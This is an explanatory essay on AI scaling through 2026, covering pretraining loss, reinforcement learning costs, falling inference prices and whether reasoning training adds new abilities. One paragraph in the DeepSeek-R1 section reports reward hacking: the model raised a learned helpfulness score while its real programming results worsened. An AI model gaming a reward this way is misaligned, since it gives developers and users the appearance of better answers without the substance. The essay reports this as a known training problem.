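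Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He observed that computing power keeps growing but that there is only one internet of text. He concluded that developers would have to change their methods, and suggested agents, machine-made data and more inference compute as possibilities. Sutskever said in the same talk that he expected superintelligent systems, although people have often quoted his remark about pre-training as an admission that progress was ending.

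The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 did more than any of these to spread the idea that AI progress had hit a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. On launch day, the software that chose which version of the model should answer malfunctioned, making GPT-5 seem worse than it was, and many users asked for GPT-4o back. Within a week, Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI never got much better.

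GPT-5 was only a small improvement over o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. It scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, while o3 scored 147. This small gain would be evidence against larger training runs only if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 in a much larger run. The version number suggested a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's, but data that OpenAI published in 2026 make that very unlikely. Capability also kept rising after GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 in March 2026.

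### OpenAI's record of its own losses

The missing evidence came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped AI companies would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. He gave the losses as log-perplexity, another name for the loss L.

OpenAI measured all its models on the same sample of code from its private codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A score of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent. This difference compounds with each token, so if both models perform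 at their average on 100 tokens of code, the better one gives the actual text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased model. Techkoll, a Swedish technology news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

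The slower of those two averages includes a long pause. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, the loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in the whole period before the breakpoint. The loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He treats the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception and notes that its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So the run that disappointed people in 2024 did produce a model that was better at predicting text. Critics who suspected that OpenAI's pretraining had stopped improving were largely right about those years, apart from GPT-4.5, but they were wrong to think the pause was permanent.

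Why it ended is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a base model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then apply the fixes together and use computing capacity it already had, so the loss would drop steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. The commenter does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

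Anthropic's results offer some support for this account. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers noted that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, when OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 was less clear. This fits the account because a company that had not stumbled would have had less catching up to do. But OpenAI's earlier troubles cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR cautions that the companies used different test data, so the two curves are not directly comparable.

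Pretraining has not reached a plateau, but OpenAI's figures are much weaker evidence about whether larger runs are worth their price. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Better training methods and better data can lower the loss without a larger run. OpenAI's graph combines these effects with those of larger runs and leaves out what each model cost.

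### The AI100 report

Twelve days before Pachocki's post, a 12-person expert panel gave a gloomier assessment of scaling. The panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, was convened for the third of the assessments of the field that Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) commissions every five years. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is meeting limits, because new, high-quality data are running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

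OpenAI's figures contradict the panel only if "limits" means that models have stopped getting better at prediction. The shortage of text and the rising cost both follow from the Chinchilla formula, and a falling loss removes neither. If better algorithms caused most of the fall in loss in 2026, the panel was partly right about where progress would come from. It also wrote that AI is "not yet paying its way", which is a judgement about investment returns, not capability. The panel warned readers that the report would be out of date by the time they read it.

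### What loss on private code measures

Private code makes a good test because a model cannot have memorised it. Public benchmarks leak into training data when people post the questions and answers online, but OpenAI's developers knew their own codebase was not on the internet. In the talk summarised in *GPT 4.5*, one of them called the codebase the company's best test of this kind.

OpenAI's graph covers only one kind of text, and newer models train on more code than older ones did. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the graph may therefore exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this concern on 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It measured the losses of their base models, which had only been through pretraining, on code, web text and miscellaneous documents from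 after the models' training. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes Ord's objection less worrying but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's private models.

The figure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 200. If the file contains 250 tokens, the average error per token is 0.80. If a new system divides the same file into 230 longer tokens, the average rises to 0.87, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed how it divides text with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the flat years may hide some progress. The change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the system again. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

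Even a perfect measurement of a model's loss would not show what the model can do. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Developers can forecast a planned model's loss quite well, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

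Reinforcement learning adds to the gap, because it can improve a model greatly without lowering its pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Among Ivanov's open-weight models with the same loss, the ECI score rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half the overall rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

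The faster fall in OpenAI's loss has not produced a matching jump in capability either. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in trend in early 2026. Three METR researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models also differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores in years when the loss hardly moves.

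## How reasoning models gain accuracy and what the gains cost

OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis. So for about 18 months, OpenAI improved its models after pretraining, by training them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and by letting them write much more before answering. A developer pays for training once, but the extra writing costs money every time somebody uses the model.

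### Training on problems with checkable answers

DeepSeek published the first detailed account of the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model and without worked solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model wrote 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. An attempt also earned credit for setting out its working in the required format, but the reward did not depend on how the model had reasoned.

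The training procedure compares attempts at the same question with each other. It calculates an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A limit on the size of each adjustment stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

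A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rarer, up to about +2.65 when only one of the eight is correct. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, presumably because attempts in which it rechecked its work were more often correct.

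Researchers dispute whether such training creates new abilities, but DeepSeek's was cheap compared with pretraining. Its released model, R1, went through further stages that made its reasoning readable and improved its general writing. The company put the computing cost of R1-Zero and R1 together at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour and excluding preparatory experiments. Pretraining the underlying model had cost around $6 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

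How well the method works depends on the checker. DeepSeek also trained a model to score answers for helpfulness. When it used those scores as rewards, the scores kept rising while the trained model's results on programming contests got worse. The model had learned to score well without answering better, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training stage. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. R1 was not much better at that work than DeepSeek's previous model.

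### Longer working and repeated attempts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar jump four months before DeepSeek. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI then raised o1's accuracy by spending more computation on each problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 83 per cent, and using a scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. With about a thousand times the computation, o1 went from 11.1 to 13.9 correct answers on a 15-question paper.

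Taking a vote among a model's answers helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3 to only 78.0 per cent, probably because it tended to repeat the same wrong answers. Repeated attempts help far more when an external test can identify a correct answer. A version of o1 specialised for programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

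OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

The philosopher Toby Ord measured the slopes of these lines in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He estimated that raising accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The table gives the intermediate steps, assuming the lines stay straight.

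| Accuracy | Inference compute needed | Reinforcement learning compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 35% | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 65% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

If an answer costs one cent at 20 per cent accuracy, it costs ten cents at 50 per cent and a dollar at 80 per cent. The second gain of 30 percentage points adds ten times as much to the cost as the first.

Customers face the same choice with current models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has five levels of effort. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the average task in its general index costs $1.42 at the lowest level and $6.24 at the highest. It also found that moving from the second-highest level to the highest raises the model's score from 55 to 57 and roughly doubles the time per task.

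### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

Ord argues that the early reasoning models owed most of their improvement to longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model it probably came from. When both wrote about the same amount, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its gain came from writing about 30 times as much. By his rough estimate, reinforcement learning had added 1 per cent to the cost of training such models, while getting the best results multiplied the cost of using them by 30. Selling more answers does not spread the cost of use, because each answer needs its own computation.

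Reinforcement learning still mattered in these models because it taught them to make good use of long answers. Ord calls this perhaps the method's most important legacy, but he disputes that developers can keep improving models by doing ever more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand at first because developers were doing so little of it. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or about 9 per cent. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold rise. A chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

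Developers get modest gains for the money they spend on reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that giving o3 ten times as much of it as o1 improved accuracy about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens would have. He attributes this partly to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single score. By his figures, reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

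Ord calculates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. He thinks developers had already increased reinforcement learning by about that much by November 2025, while at most doubling their training costs, because they started from almost nothing. A second such increase would multiply the whole cost by a million. He expected "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended.

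The basic arithmetic is sound, but the million is a rough figure because it combines slopes from a few of OpenAI's charts with other researchers' estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, one of which comes from a study of board games. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning, but objects that the slopes depend on the training method, which has probably improved since o3. Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled, but SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining and can scale it up again.

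### Where reinforcement learning levels off

A straight line on an accuracy chart has to end somewhere, since no model can score more than 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for the shape of the whole curve. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

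R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's accuracy after training compute C, and R₀ is its starting accuracy. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri's team estimated A at 0.645 and B at 1.70 from the first half of the run, and the second half followed the predicted curve closely. With B at 1.70, the model achieves 76 per cent of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 98 per cent at ten times C_mid, so more training of the same kind beyond that point would add little.

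A forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. The team also fitted a power law, the type of formula used for pretraining, to the same first half of the run. The resulting forecast was that accuracy would eventually reach 100 per cent, but the actual curve flattened near 65 per cent. OpenAI's straight lines probably come from the steep middle of a similar curve, so neither optimists nor critics can safely extend them.

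The ceiling applies only to a particular model, method and set of problems. In an early version of the team's method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The result for the larger model weakens any forecast that treats the stages of training separately. A better pretrained model can gain more from the same reinforcement learning, so renewed progress in pretraining may have made reinforcement learning more productive too. Khatri and colleagues have not shown how far this holds in the leading companies' much larger training runs.

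Reinforcement learning also costs more per calculation than pretraining, because generating text leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. In Khatri's usual set-up, 64 of 80 chips were used only to generate attempts, and the other 16 updated the model. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's maximum speed in reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. At the middle of those ranges, the same number of calculations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning.

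### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI predicted when growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning would have to slow. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and had used ten times as much compute for its reinforcement learning. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. If reinforcement learning started at a hundredth of the total, it would catch up in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, and Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

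There is some evidence that the compute used for reinforcement learning has caught up with the compute used for pretraining. xAI's chart is one example. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports another. Cursor, which makes programming tools, said it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. These cases do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their compute.

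Total budgets are easier to track. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, and a dollar buys more computation each year, so they don't directly measure training. Still, no company can keep raising a large part of its budget tenfold every four months when the whole budget grows only three- or fourfold a year, so the compute part of the forecast followed almost entirely from arithmetic.

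Capability gains have not slowed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, although Epoch sometimes revises older scores by a few points.

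Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome, writing that reasoning models might keep improving quickly if better data and algorithms had caused most of their progress. Better pretraining probably also helped in 2026. Without figures from the developers, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, or whether reinforcement learning at the leading companies has slowed. But a limit on the growth of one input has not stalled progress so far.

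### The falling price of a given score

Ord's argument about inference has a different weakness. He looked at what new models cost when they were the best available, but the cost of matching their performance then falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell less than the token count did. According to Epoch AI, it fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five in a year.

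Several improvements together produce these price drops. Developers train small models on the output of large ones (distillation). They also reduce the computation needed to generate each token, buy chips that do more work for the money, and teach models to reason in fewer words. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that an AI system can first do for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

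Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. A steady 13-fold annual fall would have reduced it only about 47-fold in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what language models cost to run, cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on AIME.

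The cost of matching a leading model can fall within months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's overall score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Astra cost $6.24 per task at its highest effort, so 15 per cent of that is about 94 cents.

Price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in tests of programming agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 60 per cent of the cost per task, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

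These falling prices have limits as evidence. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and are often more brittle, so the cost of equally reliable work may be falling more slowly than the cost of the same benchmark score. Most of the figures are also prices charged to customers. A developer competing for market share can charge less than its costs, in which case a price cut is weak evidence of greater efficiency.

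Even with these reservations, if prices fall this much every year, any fixed task is unlikely to stay expensive. A company that uses AI to sort the same kind of insurance claim every day can switch to a cheaper model each year without losing accuracy. Ord's evidence is stronger for customers who always want the best model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running the leading models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer.

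Developers pay for the expensive first version of a capability, then have only a short time to charge a premium before a cheaper model, sometimes their own, offers the same performance. Lower prices have not reduced developers' bills, because greater use, harder tasks and new training runs have more than outweighed the savings. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

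## Whether reasoning models acquire new abilities

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning gives a language model no new abilities and only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. If they are right, the gains from reinforcement learning will run out. Suppose a pretrained model solves 10 per cent of a set of problems on its first attempt, but could solve 70 per cent with hundreds of attempts at each. Reinforcement learning might raise the first-attempt score towards 70 per cent, but further progress would require a better pretrained model.

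The training method gives this argument some support, because a model learns nothing from a question that it never answers correctly. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking, no training can add an answer that the model could not have written before. The dispute is about whether training can make a model regularly produce answers that it would practically never have produced otherwise.

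### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known criticism of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They argued that scores on mathematics benchmarks were hard to interpret because models might have seen the questions in training. They instead used four puzzles, which they could make harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same. A simulator checked every move.

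In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves. Five discs need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

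In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee's team tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the easiest puzzles, models that answered without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored almost zero on the hardest puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi nearly every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Around that point they also started to write less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

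### Output limits and impossible crossings

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised two main objections. One was that Apple asked for a complete list of moves, which could exceed its limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution needs about 10,000 tokens, but a fifteen-disc solution has 32,767 moves and needs more than 300,000.

Even if the answer fits, one wrong move makes it incorrect. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle with eight discs on 77 per cent of its attempts, with ten discs on 36 per cent and with twelve discs on less than 2 per cent. A small, constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse in reasoning as discs are added.

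The other objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under these rules. Apple included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure, even if the model correctly recognised that there was no solution.

Apple's researchers dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than twelve discs from a revised version. They kept their main conclusion because the models had failed long before they reached their output limit. The eight-disc tower takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came after about 40. A steady error rate does not explain this well, because a model that made one mistake in every 40 moves would fail the five-disc tower more than half the time, yet Claude almost always solved it. The models seem to have made more mistakes per move as the tower grew.

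Other researchers confirmed part of this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still failed at around eight discs. But it reliably solved the river crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used no more than eight discs, allowed 30,000 tokens, and concluded that length was not the main limit.

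The experiment still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 lost track of a long, exact procedure at modest puzzle sizes, even when they had the instructions and enough room to follow them. It is much weaker evidence that such models face a fundamental barrier to reasoning, because the results varied so much from puzzle to puzzle. Shojaee's team at Apple also barred the models from using tools, in order to test the models' own reasoning. A model that can run code could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of any size by writing a few lines, so the experiment has little bearing on systems that use tools.

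The same experiments contain some evidence that reasoning training adds new abilities. Apple compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same models and gave each version the same total number of tokens, so the non-reasoning versions could make more attempts. The non-reasoning versions roughly caught up on a standard set of mathematics problems, but not on the medium-difficulty puzzles.

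### Counting attempts with pass@k

Two months before Apple's paper, a team at Tsinghua University had tested the idea more directly by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

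pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the trained model solves it on 60 per cent.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 23% | 99% |
| 20 | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% |

The two models' scores differ widely when each gets one attempt and are almost equal when each gets a hundred. On this measure, training has made the model more reliable but has not enabled it to solve anything new.

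With enough attempts, the base model can even overtake the trained model. Suppose there is a second problem, which the base model solves on 2 per cent of its attempts and the trained model never solves, because training has narrowed the range of methods it tries. Averaged over both problems, the trained model's chance of success with one attempt is 30 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for the base model. With a hundred attempts, the base model's chance is 93 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

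Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 questions from the two 2024 AIME exams, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one of the team's own training runs, the first-attempt score on new problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent.

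By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained to imitate its written reasoning, beat its base model when both were given the same number of attempts, however large. So a model can gain new abilities after pretraining, at least from a stronger teacher, but this doesn't show how the teacher got them.

### Whether the reasoning was correct

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's team tried to rule this out by reading the models' reasoning on problems they rarely got right. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and it had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. It had done the same for five out of six hard AIME questions.

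Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another AI model to check reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

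They also explained why training that marks only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 20 per cent. Sound attempts then score, on average, about 1.0 standard deviations above the group average, and faulty ones about 0.4 below it. Training therefore favours the sound attempts, even though nobody marks their reasoning.

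Yue's readers checked only a few dozen problems. Wen's automatic judge checked many more, but it was a fairly small model that could make mistakes, so neither check settles the question for mathematics. The programming results are stronger evidence for Yue's side, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### Longer training

Many of the models in Yue's study had trained briefly and on one subject. NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) project trained for much longer and on more subjects. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a small model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, for about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy. The researchers occasionally replaced that reference with a newer copy, which let the model keep changing without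 becoming unstable. The model's first-attempt scores rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles.

NVIDIA took ProRL as evidence that enough training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Wu's team, which included NVIDIA researchers, tested the released models with thousands of attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On one graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the first-attempt score from 12 to 96 per cent, but the starting and trained models both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

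ProRL therefore produced a few new successes and made many existing ones more reliable. More training of the same kind did not change this, at least for NVIDIA, whose later article *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

### How reliability can become a new ability

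Greater reliability matters more on longer problems. If a model must get five steps right to solve a problem, and gets each one right 5 per cent of the time, it will succeed about once in 3.2 million attempts. If training raises that rate to 60 per cent, it will succeed about once in 13. The training has only strengthened steps the model could already do, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that the base model could solve the whole problem.

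A trained model can also combine steps into new procedures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, showed this with an artificial task in which they knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than that.

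The model learned shortcuts. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". Nobody had shown it such a step or rewarded it for taking one. The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The team found a similar effect when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits. How well the shortcuts developed depended on what the model had practised in pretraining.

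Other recent experiments found that trained models relied mostly on abilities their base models already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued another training run for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, which they considered a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that supplying a suitable opening to the answer was enough to bring one base model close to the accuracy of its trained version.

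These results are compatible if short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly draws out what a model can already do, while longer training can build new procedures from skills it already has. Most of this evidence comes from small models. The leading companies train far larger models for longer, and outsiders cannot compare those models with their pretrained versions.

### The ARC-AGI tests

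Another kind of evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that a person can solve without special knowledge and that a model is unlikely to have met in training. ARC-AGI-2, which it announced in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. "ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6 per cent. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

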